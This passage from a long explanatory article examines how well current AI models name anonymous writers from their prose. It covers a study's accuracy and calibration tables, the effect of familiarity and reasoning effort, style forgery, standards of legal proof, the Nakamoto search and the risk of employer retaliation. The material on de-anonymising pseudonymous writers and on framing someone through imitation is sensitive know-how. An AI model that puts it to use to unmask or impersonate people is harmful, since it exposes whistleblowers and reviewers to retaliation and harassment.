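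Much of the remaining shortfall comes from reviews that were apparently written by AI. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified 770 of the 1,559 journal reviews as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those, compared with 39.3% of the rest. The ICML reviews date from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, which also helps explain why Fable 5.2 did so well on them.

The scoring behind the 46.2% for papers was lenient, because naming any co-author counted as a success. A paper with eight authors had eight correct answers, and a reader who knows the field could often guess a member of the team from the subject alone. Excluding the 30 papers that Pangram classified as AI-generated, the figure rises to 57.3%.

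Fable 5.2 was much better at recognising stories by famous authors. It recognised all 15 stories by the five best-known authors, each of whom has more than a million ratings on the book website Goodreads. Such authors seldom need anonymity unless they want to publish under another name, as J. K. Rowling did. A model might now expose such a pseudonym from one chapter.

The Reddit results matter more to ordinary pseudonymous writers. Each comment contained at least 200 words, and the model had to give the exact username. Accuracy was 79% in r/cpp, a community for C++ programmers, 50% in one about programming language design, and 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train their models on more programming discussions because these help the models write code.

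The overall figure of 31% is a share of comments, and the most active users wrote a disproportionate number of them. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once. The selection also leans towards technical and academic communities, where long comments are common, so the share among all Reddit users would almost certainly be much lower.

These comments were already public under their authors' usernames, so naming the username exposed nobody. The danger is that a model will connect an unsigned text to its writer's old account. That might be somewhat harder than the test, in which the model had to recognise new comments in communities where many of the users had been writing for years. An unsigned complaint on another website would have a different subject and probably a different tone.

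### How the researchers protected the reviewers

Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had legitimate access to the reviews because he had been a program co-chair of ICML 2020. The University of Maryland's ethics board approved the study. Daumé ran all the experiments on the ICML reviews himself, and his co-authors never saw the texts. He checked the models' answers on his own systems, so the reviewers' real names and the key linking them to their reviews never went to an AI company. The paper reports only totals and quotes none of the reviews.

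The researchers sent the texts to outside companies under contracts that exclude the texts from training. For DeepSeek's model, they used only hosts that promise not to retain data. The study found that a model can restore the right name to more than half of the texts, so removing names protected the reviewers less than it would in most studies, where it would count as a strong safeguard. Their privacy depended mainly on the companies' contractual promises.

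The restrictions also meant that further experiments on the ICML reviews would have required a new approval, so the researchers tested the effects of topic, self-citation and paraphrasing only on other collections. The models succeeded with the ICML reviews, but we have less evidence about how they did it.

Two of the twelve researchers work for companies with an interest in the subject. Bradley Emi is at Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, and John Wieting is at Google DeepMind. Pangram also gave the study free credits, and Google supported it through an academic award. The other ten list universities as their employers, and none is at Anthropic, whose models did best. The choice of detector affects only the figures that leave out AI-generated texts, such as the rise from 46.2% to 57.3% for papers, and not the headline result for ICML.

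### Recognising an author without having seen the text

If a model was trained on a copy of a text that included the author's name, it could name the author without recognising anything about the writing. This is the main reason to distrust tests that use published essays or famous novels. The study's choice of texts addresses this problem in two ways.

The ICML reviews and their authors' identities had never been public, so a model could not have memorised who wrote them. The same is true of the researchers' own reviews, except that the text of 19 of them was online without a name.

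The public texts all appeared after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, so that model can't have been trained on them. Fable 5.2's case is slightly less certain. Its main training data end in June 2026, but Anthropic released it in November, after the researchers had collected the texts. Companies continue to adjust a model after its main training, so a few of the texts could conceivably have reached Fable 5.2 that way. This could have inflated its lead over Opus 5.5 on Reddit, but it couldn't have affected the ICML result, and Opus 5.5 did nearly as well there.

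The models must therefore have learned about the authors from their other writing. Most ICML reviewers' signed public writing is probably research papers, which usually have several authors and follow strict conventions. A review is shorter, blunter and less polished. A model can recognise a review's author only from something that carries over from one type of writing to another, such as a way of arguing, a favourite objection or a technical interest. Piper's school report and Stevens's jiu-jitsu paragraphs suggested that such traits carry over, and the ICML reviews show it for thousands of people.

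Ruth Hallam's essay should be easier to connect to her than a review is to its author's papers, because her blog covers the same subject and she writes it alone. But AI companies have much more reason to collect machine-learning papers and discussions of C++ than a blog on reservoirs.

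## What gives a writer away, and how much public writing is enough

A model's ability to name Ruth Hallam depends on how many clues to her identity the T. Marsh essay contains and how much the model has learned about her elsewhere. Desai and colleagues studied both factors with other writers. Models seem to use a writer's subjects as well as their style. The newest model needs much less public writing to identify someone than a model released seven weeks earlier.

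### Subject and style

An expert can sometimes guess who wrote a paper by knowing who works on its subject. To measure how often a model can do this, Desai and colleagues took 34 new papers on language technology that an AI-text detector had classified as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name one senior and one early-career researcher who work on the problem, telling it that they were not asking who wrote the paper. For 12% of the papers, at least one of the two people it named was an author. This rose to 53% when it was given the title and abstract instead of keywords. When it read the full text and was asked for the most likely senior and junior author, it named at least one actual author for 76% of the papers.

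These percentages represent 4, 18 and 26 papers, so they are rough, but the differences are large. They show that a broad topic is rarely enough to identify the authors. The effect of style remains unclear, because an abstract describes the topic far more exactly than five keywords and also contains the authors' prose. The full text adds more of their prose, but also their methods, data and references to earlier work.

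A similar test with signed journal reviews gave a clearer result. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer for 2% of 789 reviews when given only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and for 28% when given the review itself. Knowing the field helps very little, because many people are usually qualified to review a given paper. But a review's content includes the reviewer's opinions and favourite objections as well as the topic, so writing style may not explain the whole difference.

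Fable 5.2's explanation of how it correctly identified one reviewer suggests how the clues may combine. The reviewer, writing for *Nature Sustainability*, described themselves as primarily a wellbeing researcher and took a specialist's view of the Easterlin paradox, the observation that countries do not seem to become happier in the long run as they get richer. According to the model's explanation, these clues left only a few specialists, and the British spelling and slightly non-native grammar ruled out most of them.

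Other researchers have altered texts to try to separate style from content. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a separate language model on the writing of each of eight authors and checked which model best predicted a new text. This identified the author every time. When they kept only the content words or only the function words, the models still picked up each author's habits, though less well. When they kept only the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, the models struggled to tell the authors apart.

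Content alone can identify an author. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) describes a program that attributed 53% of genuine research abstracts to the right author, and still 31% when a language model had written the abstracts in a neutral style from the same outlines. A system that seems to recognise style may therefore have learned mainly which authors write about which topics, an error that *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) calls the "content-confound problem".

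People also write differently in different places. In *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), which covers 40,000 authors in four genres, attribution was less accurate in Reddit communities that were not in the system's training data.

### Citing one's own work

Reviewers often tell authors to cite more papers, some of which the reviewers wrote themselves. Of the 1,559 signed journal reviews in the study, 106 cited the reviewer's work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these, compared with 17% of the rest.

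The gap is larger than the effect of the citation itself. Reviewers who cite their own work must have published something, and many are probably well established, so they would be easier to name even without the citation. In addition, about half of the reviews without a self-citation were apparently written by AI, and models can rarely name the person behind those. If we leave those reviews out, the study's totals imply that Fable 5.2 named roughly a third of the reviewers who did not cite themselves.

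Avoiding self-citation is therefore sensible but not enough. Reviews with a self-citation made up only about a quarter of Fable 5.2's correct answers on this collection, because so few reviews contained one. The pattern was similar for the new research papers, where Opus 5.5 named an author for 61% of the 18 papers that cited the authors' earlier work and 30% of the others.

Bloggers cite themselves by linking to old posts or using phrases such as "as I have argued before". Ruth wouldn't do either in a pseudonymous essay, but citing her favourite inquiry report may give her away in much the same way.

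### Do the stated reasons explain the answer?

Kelsey Piper writes in The Argument that models often gave poor reasons for correct answers. Claude justified naming her as the author of a film review by claiming that effective altruists, who try to do good as efficiently as possible, famously love the film, which she doubts. ChatGPT told her that her college application essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. She calls such justifications "absolute nonsense" and suggests that the models respond to tiny habits in her prose and make up the reasons afterwards.

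A reader of her column had asked Claude Opus 4.6 about this. It replied that it keeps no memory of how it arrived at an answer, so it constructs the most plausible connection between the question and the answer. That may be true, but the reader's evidence for it is another explanation a model gave of itself, which may have been constructed in the same way.

Desai and colleagues knew which answers were right, so they could check whether the reasons Fable 5.2 gave were related to its success. They had GPT-6.1 Sol sort the explanations for 5,000 of the ICML peer reviews into 77 topics, with nine or ten topics per explanation. Fable 5.2 was right more often when it pointed to technical reasoning or to the earlier research a reviewer mentioned. It was wrong more often when it mentioned the review's format or said that the author was a researcher or an anonymous reviewer.

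The strongest of these correlations, for remarks about format, was −0.36, so these remarks account for only about 13% of the variation in whether the answer was right. The pattern is also compatible with Piper's theory. A model that has recognised nobody still has to produce an explanation, and it can always use the text's format, such as the layout of a peer review. The uninformative explanation would then result from the failure to recognise anyone.

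The models' explanations are largely consistent. When Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon judged the same text three times, it cited nearly the same evidence each time, with an average agreement of about 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on which clue had been decisive was lower, at 0.73 for Opus 5.5 and 0.79 for Argon. The researchers also had Argon search the web to check factual claims from the explanations, and it found support for 96% of the 5,414 claims it could assess. But an explanation can correctly name the inventor of a method that a reviewer mentions even if the model didn't use that fact to identify the reviewer.

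Testing whether a clue matters requires removing it and asking the model again. The topic tests do this crudely, by removing everything except the subject. Paraphrasing changes the style but keeps the content, and it lowers accuracy, though authors can still be identified. These results suggest that models use both style and content, but they don't confirm the reasons a model gives for a particular answer. If Ruth asked a model why it had named her and deleted every clue it listed, she could easily miss the ones it had used.

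### Counting posts and readers

The Reddit comments allow the most direct measurement of how much public writing is enough. Desai and colleagues counted each user's posts and comments in the same community between June 2025 and May 2026, then compared this count with how often the models named the user from a new comment.

| Posts and comments in that year | New comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
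|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Accuracy rises steadily with the number of posts, and no number is low enough to make a user safe. Five hundred posts a year is about ten a week, which is a lot for most people but normal for a forum's regulars. The count excludes posts in other communities and from earlier years, so a user with 20 posts in the table's year may have written thousands before it. Some of the 13% in the second row are probably such users.

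For fiction, the researchers used the number of ratings an author's books had received on Goodreads.

| Goodreads ratings | Stories | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 71 | 4% | 0% |
| Fewer than 100 | 39 | 18% | 3% |
| 100–999 | 34 | 24% | 9% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 28 | 50% | 21% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 100,000–1 million | 9 | 100% | 89% |
| More than 1 million | 15 | 100% | 100% |

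Ratings measure how many people have read an author, and a widely read author may have published only two short books. But readers quote those books, review them and argue about them online, and this writing can end up in a model's training data. What other people write about an author may therefore matter nearly as much as the author's own output, so writers can't fully control how well models can identify them.

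The number of papers an ICML reviewer had published hardly predicted how often Fable 5.2 named them (a correlation of 0.13), and neither did their number of citations (0.11). The correlation was higher, at 0.31, with how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a major machine-learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Paper counts may predict poorly because most papers have several authors, so someone with 80 papers may have written the sentences of only ten.

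### Asking a model whom it knows

The researchers also compared the models' success with their familiarity ratings, which run from 0 (unknown) to 3 (very familiar). They averaged two separate ratings for each person.

The ratings predict success surprisingly well. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but it named the right person for 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. Across the other collections, about 90% of Opus 5.5's correct answers were for writers rated at least 1.5, who wrote only 45% of the texts.

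On Reddit, an account's familiarity rating predicted whether Opus 5.5 could identify it better than its number of posts did. If we pick one account that Opus 5.5 could identify and one that it couldn't, the identified account has the higher rating 89% of the time and the higher post count 78% of the time. Even among equally active users, Opus 5.5 identified between 17% and 56% of those with a rating of at least 1.5, and no more than 14% of those with lower ratings.

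The post count covers one community for one year, while familiarity reflects everything about the person that the model retained, including old posts, copies on other websites and other people's replies. Familiarity also depends on what the AI company left out of the training data, so the model will give a 0 to someone who wrote a million words on a forum that no company collected.

One model's ratings of writers also predict how often another model can identify them. Gemini 4 Argon named the reviewer for 31% of the signed journal reviews by people whom Opus 5.5 rated at least 1.5, and for only 3% of the other reviews. Different companies evidently train their models on many of the same texts, so a writer who is familiar to one model can't expect to be unfamiliar to another.

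A model can know someone's name without knowing how they write, as with many footballers. The researchers found the same thing among Reddit users. Of the 565 accounts in their experiment, Opus 5.5 was familiar with 385 but could identify only 166 of those from their real comments. The researchers then gave it just a username and a community, had it write two comments in that user's style, and had Opus 5.5 guess who had written them. It named the intended user at least once for 45% of the 166 accounts, but for only 4% of the 219 that it was familiar with and couldn't identify. For those 219, the model seems to have learned that the account exists without learning much about its style.

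### Longer texts and more reasoning

A longer text contains more clues about who wrote it. Fable 5.2 identified the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words. But each group had only about 30 stories, and the long ones may have come from better-known authors, so length might explain less of the difference than it seems to.

Six researchers contributed reviews from their own files, and the results fit the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are short texts that summarise other reviewers' opinions. Meta-reviews are probably harder to attribute both because they are short and because a person summarising other people's arguments reveals fewer of their own.

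A short passage can be enough for a model to identify a writer who is well represented in its training data. One model identified Piper from 125 words. There is no fixed minimum length, because a sentence about an unusual experience can reveal more about the writer than three pages of general remarks.

How long the model reasons also matters. Users can set current models to reason briefly or at length before answering, and longer reasoning costs more. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 gave the right username, in per cent.

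| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Slightly familiar | 8.0 | 6.7 | 18.0 | 38.2 |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| Very familiar | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 89.0 |

Reasoning makes little difference for the best-known users, whom the model identifies almost at once. It helps most with users who are only slightly known, about whom the model has apparently stored something that takes several attempts to retrieve. Desai and colleagues compare this pattern to factual questions, where longer reasoning helps models more with obscure facts than with famous ones.

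The slightly familiar group had only 19 accounts, so the true figure at maximum effort could be well above or below 38%. But Opus 5.5 improved similarly, from 11% to 34%. The study's main tests did not use the maximum setting, so they probably understate what someone willing to pay for more reasoning could achieve.

### Newer models and downloadable ones

Fable 5.2 improved on Opus 5.5 mostly at identifying writers who were neither very famous nor inactive. Both models recognised every story by the most famous authors and almost none of the inactive Reddit users. Fable 5.2 identified users with 51 to 200 posts about as often as Opus 5.5 identified users with more than 500. With fiction, it did about as well on authors with a few hundred Goodreads ratings as Opus 5.5 did on authors with a few thousand. A writer who was relatively safe from Opus 5.5 could therefore be much more exposed to Fable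 5.2 without publishing anything more.

Some of the apparent progress may be the difference between two series of models, so the results don't show that the amount of writing needed falls this fast every two months. Fable is a separate and more expensive series than Opus. In the study's tests on detecting AI-written text, Fable 5.2 cost about $195 per 1,000 documents and Opus 5.5 about $55. The previous version, Fable 5.1, came out three weeks before Opus 5.5, but the researchers didn't test it on human authors.

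Price also matters when comparing closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Among the 34 new papers the detector classified as human-written, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named an author for 18% and Fable 5.2 for 85%. But Flash cost only about $2 per 1,000 documents in the detection tests, and on Reddit it did as well as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model.

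Flash also shows its reasoning, which in this case was mostly hedging and indecision. The researchers tested larger open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, only on detecting AI-written text. How well these models can name authors matters because no company can monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers.

### Old writing

Old texts may be harder for models to recognise, because people's style changes with age and most of what models have learned about a living blogger probably comes from the past 15 or 20 years. The only evidence is a few personal experiments, with mixed results.

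Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT both recognised Piper's 15-year-old college essay. Another prolific blogger tried the same thing with four drafts of application essays from 2003, each 332 to 602 words long. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all failed to identify the blogger from any of them, though each had done so from three short unpublished passages written recently. The blogger concluded that their own style had changed more than Piper's.

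That is possible, but the subjects differed too. Besides the clue about debating, Piper's essay already praised questioning one's own assumptions, a typical theme of her later columns. The other blogger's recent passages were about family life and the ventilation at a dance, subjects they often write about. Essays written at 18 might be about neither. Megan McArdle's results also fit a gradual change, since Opus 4.7 needed slightly more text to identify her from her 20-year-old novel than from a newer one, but the two novels are in different genres.

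An old manuscript may therefore be a little safer to publish anonymously than a new one. A short break gives much less protection, since Lermen and colleagues could still match most Reddit histories across a one-year gap.

### A columnist, a forum user and someone who has hardly published

Helen Marlow, an invented columnist, has written a weekly newspaper column for 15 years. Other journalists quote her, and readers complain about her on social media. A model would almost certainly rate its familiarity with her at 3. The results for ICML reviewers with that rating suggest that if she published an unsigned 1,000-word essay on politics, there would be roughly a three-in-four chance that Fable 5.2 would name her. The chance might be higher, since a column is more personal than a peer review. It would be lower for a chapter of a novel, and probably much lower for assembly instructions. Writing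 less from now on would not help her, because the model has already learned enough to recognize her writing.

Sam Okafor, also invented, posts about 600 comments a year under one username in a forum for C++ programmers. If he wrote another long comment there from a new account, Fable 5.2 would have about a 70% chance of identifying his old username. An unsigned complaint about his landlord would be harder to attribute, but if the model did link it to his username, anyone could search years of his posts for his town and employer.

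Irene Tabb has published two letters in a local newspaper and has no public accounts. A model would almost certainly give her a 0 and is very unlikely to name her from memory. Fable 5.2's 7.7% at maximum effort was for Reddit accounts it had labelled unfamiliar, some of which had probably left faint traces in its training data, whereas Irene has left almost none. If she writes a pseudonymous complaint about the school where she works, the greater risks are that a colleague recognises the incidents she describes or that a model names somebody else.

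Ruth Hallam falls between Sam and Irene. Her 300 posts in eight years come to about 38 a year, which would put her in the group of Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 named 13% of the time. That figure may be too low for her, because a blog post is usually longer than a comment and hers carry her real name, but AI companies may have collected only part of her blog. If a model were slightly familiar with her, the Reddit results would suggest a chance of naming her of about 18% at high effort and 38% at maximum. A model relying on memory alone would therefore probably fail today, which makes the premise that Ruth has published enough the weakest one so far. The premise would be much stronger if other water engineers often quoted her, or if someone gave the model her blog to read alongside the essay.

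## How far a model's answer can be trusted

Suppose a model names Ruth Hallam as the author of the T. Marsh essay. The confidence score that comes with the name helps whoever asked decide how much to believe it, but the score's meaning depends on the model and on whose texts people give it.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Desai and colleagues tested the calibration of six models on about 3,100 public texts (journal reviews, research papers, stories and Reddit comments). All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column shows shares of all the model's answers.

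| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | Answers with at least 25% confidence | Share of those that were right | Wrong with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 17 | 25 | 87 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17 | 15 | 18 | 76 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 17 | 23 | 29 | 53 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 22 | 27 | 53 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 | 14 | 16 | 52 | 1.3 |
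| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 43 | 72 | 7 | 5.1 |

Fable 5.2's confidence scores are too low. Answers it gave with 25% confidence or higher were right 87% of the time. The model gave only 27% confidence when it correctly named the wellbeing researcher who had written for *Nature Sustainability*, and 93% in its answer for a new story by Joyce Carol Oates.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, is overconfident. Its average confidence was 43%, but only 5% of its answers were right, and about one answer in 20 was a wrong name with a confidence score of 80% or more. Someone who took these scores literally would reject many of Fable 5.2's correct answers and accept many of Flash's wrong ones.

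### Asking five times

A model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce different names. Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 judge 1,240 Reddit comments five times each. Its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but many individual answers changed between runs.

The model gave the same username all five times for only 404 of the comments, and that username was correct for 310 of them (77%). When the answer changed between runs, any single answer was correct only about 8% of the time.

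Repeating the question is an easy way to filter out guesses, but it can't confirm a name, because anything in the text that misled the model the first time can mislead it again. Repetition works best for well-known writers. Fable 5.2 was right in all five runs for 93% of the comments by the users it had the most information about, but for only one of the 281 comments by users it had no information about.

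### Why 87% doesn't carry over to other writers

When Fable 5.2 named an author with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. That figure applies to the mix of authors in the study, which included many prominent researchers, published novelists and active Reddit users. For 1,000 texts from a similar mix, the model would give about 250 answers at that confidence level, about 218 of them right and 32 wrong. Counting its less confident answers too, it would name about 270 authors correctly.

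For this calculation, we can treat those 270 authors as recognisable and the other 730 as unrecognisable. The model gives a confident right answer for 218 of the 270, or 81%, and a confident wrong answer for 32 of the 730, or 4.4%.

Suppose somebody gives the model 1,000 anonymous complaints from a local forum, and only 20 of the authors are recognisable. If the same rates hold, the model confidently names 16 of the 20 and gives a confident wrong name for 43 of the other 980. Only 16 of its 59 confident answers are right, so precision falls from 87% to 27%. The user can't tell from an answer which kind of group the author belongs to. Precision falls for the same reason when investigators try to link the accounts of careful people.

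The calculation assumes that confident errors are equally common in both groups, which nobody has measured. If they were half as common among the forum users, precision would be about 43%, and if they were twice as common, about 16%. They could be less common because a complaint about parking suggests no particular expert, so the model may be less likely to name a wrong one confidently. They could also be more common, because the study's unrecognised texts included hundreds of reviews that were apparently written by AI. If these rarely led to confident answers, the error rate for texts written by people must have been higher than 4.4%.

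This estimate also assumes that the 20 recognisable forum users are as easy to recognise as the 270 authors in the study. They might be less prominent, which would lower precision further. At the study's rates, a confident answer is more likely to be right than wrong only if at least 5% of the authors in a group are recognisable.

Precision drops further for models that make confident mistakes more often. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 18 right answers and 159 wrong ones, a precision of 10%.

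A stricter cut-off removes most of the errors, but also many right answers. In the study, Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence for only three per 1,000 texts. Desai and colleagues don't report how many right answers reached that level, so the table assumes that a quarter of the 270 right answers did.

| Group of 1,000 texts | Minimum confidence | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
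| Study, 270 recognisable authors | 25% | 218 | 32 | 87% |
| Study, 270 recognisable authors | 80% | 68 | 3 | 96% |
| Forum, 20 recognisable authors | 25% | 16 | 43 | 27% |
| Forum, 20 recognisable authors | 80% | 5 | 4 | 56% |

Under the stricter rule, the model misidentifies about half the forum users it names, and it misses 15 of the 20 recognisable authors. The estimate of half is uncertain because the 0.3% comes from only about nine mistakes. A few more or fewer would change the last row considerably.

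People who ask about a text often know something the model doesn't. If Ruth's manager is sure an employee wrote the essay, and the model names one of his 400 employees, he has good reason to take the answer more seriously, because a random wrong answer would probably have been a famous journalist or an academic.

When a model misattributes a specialised text, it tends to name someone who writes publicly about the subject. If Ruth is the only engineer in the region who blogs about treatment works, a model that can't identify the author may well suggest her, just as a comparison with a short list of bloggers might.

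### False leads and forged styles

Some errors come from real similarities between writers, as when Claude mistook Kelsey Piper's friends for one another. Two engineers who trained under the same manager may both write "in the round" and blame the same regulator. If a model names the wrong one, the mistake is harder to spot because anyone who checks that engineer's old reports will find the phrase there too.

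A forger can also create such similarities on purpose. In Desai and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5 judged its own imitations to be genuine for 45% of the Reddit users it both knew and could recognise, but for none of the 149 users it neither knew nor could recognise.

The test shows that one model can mistake its own imitation for the victim's writing. A different model, or a reader who has known the victim for years, would be harder to fool. However, the model had no samples to copy. A forger who wanted to frame Ruth could give it her 300 posts and could, without AI, add a reference to her favourite inquiry report and an anecdote about a failed pump.

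Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, describe how a fraudster might train a model on a victim's public posts and send emails in the victim's style. They also tested four models that are now well out of date. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best at verifying who had written a text, with 89% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the best imitator but verified authorship with only 45% accuracy. The evidence on imitation was thin, since the best imitator scored 0.13 and the worst 0.11 on a measure of how closely their word choice matched the victim's.

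Convincing imitation also lets real authors deny their work. If the manager confronts Ruth with the similarities between her blog and the essay, she can say that somebody copied her. A match in style becomes weaker evidence as styles become easier to forge, even when the match is genuine.

### What would count as proof

A lead gives investigators a reason to look at someone but, unlike proof, doesn't rule out everyone else. Police have long used writing style as a lead. In 1995, American newspapers published a 35,000-word manifesto by the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. David Kaczynski and his wife recognised the ideas and some of the phrasing as those of David's brother, Theodore. The FBI compared the manifesto with Theodore's old letters and used the similarities to help get a search warrant. Agents found a finished bomb and the original manuscript in his cabin,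 and he pleaded guilty in 1998.

The similarities alone would have been a much weaker basis for a conviction. In *United States v. Van Wyk*, a federal case from 2000, the judge allowed an FBI agent to point out similarities between disputed letters and the defendant's known writing, but not to tell the jury that the defendant had written the letters.

Forensic linguists, who analyse language for legal cases, disagree about how to compare texts to identify an author. Some look for a telling combination of odd spellings and word choices. Carole Chaski, who favours statistical methods, tested many of the usual features and found that spelling and grammar mistakes are poor evidence, because people from the same background often make the same ones. Other linguists objected that the writers in her test were too similar to each other.

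Chaski's work began with a suicide note on a home computer in the early 1990s. She concluded from its sentence structure that the dead man hadn't written it and that his roommate probably had. The roommate later confessed. Chaski had only a few possible authors to consider.

American federal judges use criteria from the 1993 Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* to help decide whether a jury may hear expert evidence. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and whether specialists generally accept it. Courts have admitted Chaski's statistical analysis of sentence structure under these criteria.

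A chatbot's answer would be difficult to use as evidence in court. Researchers have tested the method, but its error rate depends on who the possible authors are, and in a real case nobody knows how many of them the model could recognise. There are no agreed standards for how to ask the question or how often to repeat it. By the time a case came to trial, the company that runs the chatbot might have replaced the model several times. An expert couldn't explain to the jury how the model arrived at the name, since the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer.

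Many forensic scientists prefer to report a likelihood ratio, as Mosteller and Wallace did for the Federalist Papers, and let the court combine it with the other evidence. A model's confidence score mixes how well the text matches a candidate's writing with the model's assumptions about who might have written the text. A court that added its other evidence to such a score could easily count the same fact twice.

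Better proof usually comes from outside the text. A website's login records, a dated draft on the author's computer or a payment for the article can link a person to it much more directly, although someone could fake these too. A credible confession is stronger evidence than any of these.

### The search for Bitcoin's creator

The best-known recent attempt to identify a pseudonymous author shows that a lead can fall far short of proof. A reporter trying to identify Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, used AI to help compare Nakamoto's writing with that of other people interested in digital money. The New York Times published his investigation in April 2026.

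In *The Ghost in the Crypto Machine*, a column that praises the method, Bordoloi (2026) concedes that the result may be inconclusive. Bordoloi also remarks that the named man's denial is exactly what one would expect from the real Nakamoto. An innocent man would deny it too, so the denial is almost no evidence either way. A person whom a newspaper wrongly names can therefore hardly clear himself.

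Different studies of Nakamoto's writing style had already reached completely different conclusions, according to 虎嗅网's *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), a Chinese account of the search. Craig Wright, who had long claimed to be Nakamoto, was among those who ranked near the top. In 2024, the High Court in London ruled that he was not Nakamoto and that he had forged documents on a large scale. Nakamoto may also have disguised his style, an idea that had circulated for years among privacy activists, and most of the popular candidates come from that group.

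Biographical facts can sometimes provide evidence against a candidate that writing style can't. One of the leading candidates for Satoshi Nakamoto had the right technical background and had received Nakamoto's first Bitcoin payment, but he was running a race while Nakamoto was sending emails.

An unusually good test of whether someone is Nakamoto is whether they can sign a new message with his private keys, the secret numbers that control his early bitcoins. Anybody can check such a signature, and no candidate has produced one. It would be the strongest evidence so far, though a thief or an heir could have the keys too. A signature may not always be good evidence, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the keys from public data. In March 2026, Google researchers cut the estimated size of such a machine by a factor of about twenty.

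Wrongly naming someone as Nakamoto is especially dangerous because Nakamoto may own about 1.1 million bitcoins, which were worth some $139 billion at the highest price of 2025. Criminals who believe a newspaper's guess won't wait for a cryptographic signature to confirm it, and strangers have already harassed people who were wrongly identified.

### Why a suspicion can be enough

Ruth's manager doesn't have to convince a court. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. A British employment tribunal expects a fair process, but in a misconduct case it asks whether the employer reasonably believed the accusation after a reasonable investigation, so an employer who was wrong about the facts can still win.

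Many kinds of retaliation never reach a tribunal. The manager can leave Ruth off an interesting project, give her a lukewarm reference or choose her for the next round of layoffs. Since he never accuses her of anything, she gets no chance to reply. Desai and colleagues warn of similar retaliation in science, where researchers whose paper was rejected could take revenge on the reviewer they believe responsible.

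The two possible mistakes also harm different people. If the manager ignores a correct answer, the leaks may continue and embarrass him. If he acts on a wrong one, an innocent engineer loses a promotion, and the manager may never find out he was wrong. At 27% precision, he would be wrong almost three times out of four, but he might still consider a 27% chance reason enough to keep somebody away from confidential files.

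The manager will probably try to check the answer first, and this can make him too certain. Suppose the model suggested Ruth because the essay cites an inquiry report from the 1990s. He opens her blog, finds the same report in a dozen posts and takes this as confirmation. But he has only found the clue the model had already used. A real check would test something new, such as whether Ruth had access to the test results the essay describes.

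The manager could also tell Ruth that he knows. The Sunday Times had only a tip and an ambiguous style comparison when it asked J. K. Rowling's agent about the Galbraith novel, and Rowling confirmed that she had written it. If Ruth is tired, frightened or a bad liar, a weak lead may be enough to get a confession.

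## Rewriting a text to hide its author

Ruth Hallam can't take back what a model has already learned from her blog, but she can change her essay before she publishes it. She wants it to make the same argument in prose nobody can trace to her. Researchers call this kind of rewriting authorship obfuscation. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary paraphrasing, which may leave the author's style intact, and from style transfer, which usually aims for a particular style.

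A good rewrite has to hide the author, keep the meaning and read well, but these goals conflict. Suppose Ruth writes, "The filters at two treatment works have failed every winter since 2019, and the board knows it." Changing this to "Some equipment has had seasonal problems" would be much safer, but the accusation would be lost. A clumsy rewrite might keep the accusation but read so oddly that people wonder what the author is hiding.

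### An hour of disguise

In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) tested whether ordinary people could hide their writing style without help. They recruited 45 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant supplied at least 6,500 words of formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood while trying to disguise their style, with no instructions on how to do so. They then read an extract from Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their own day in his style. The whole task took about an hour on average.

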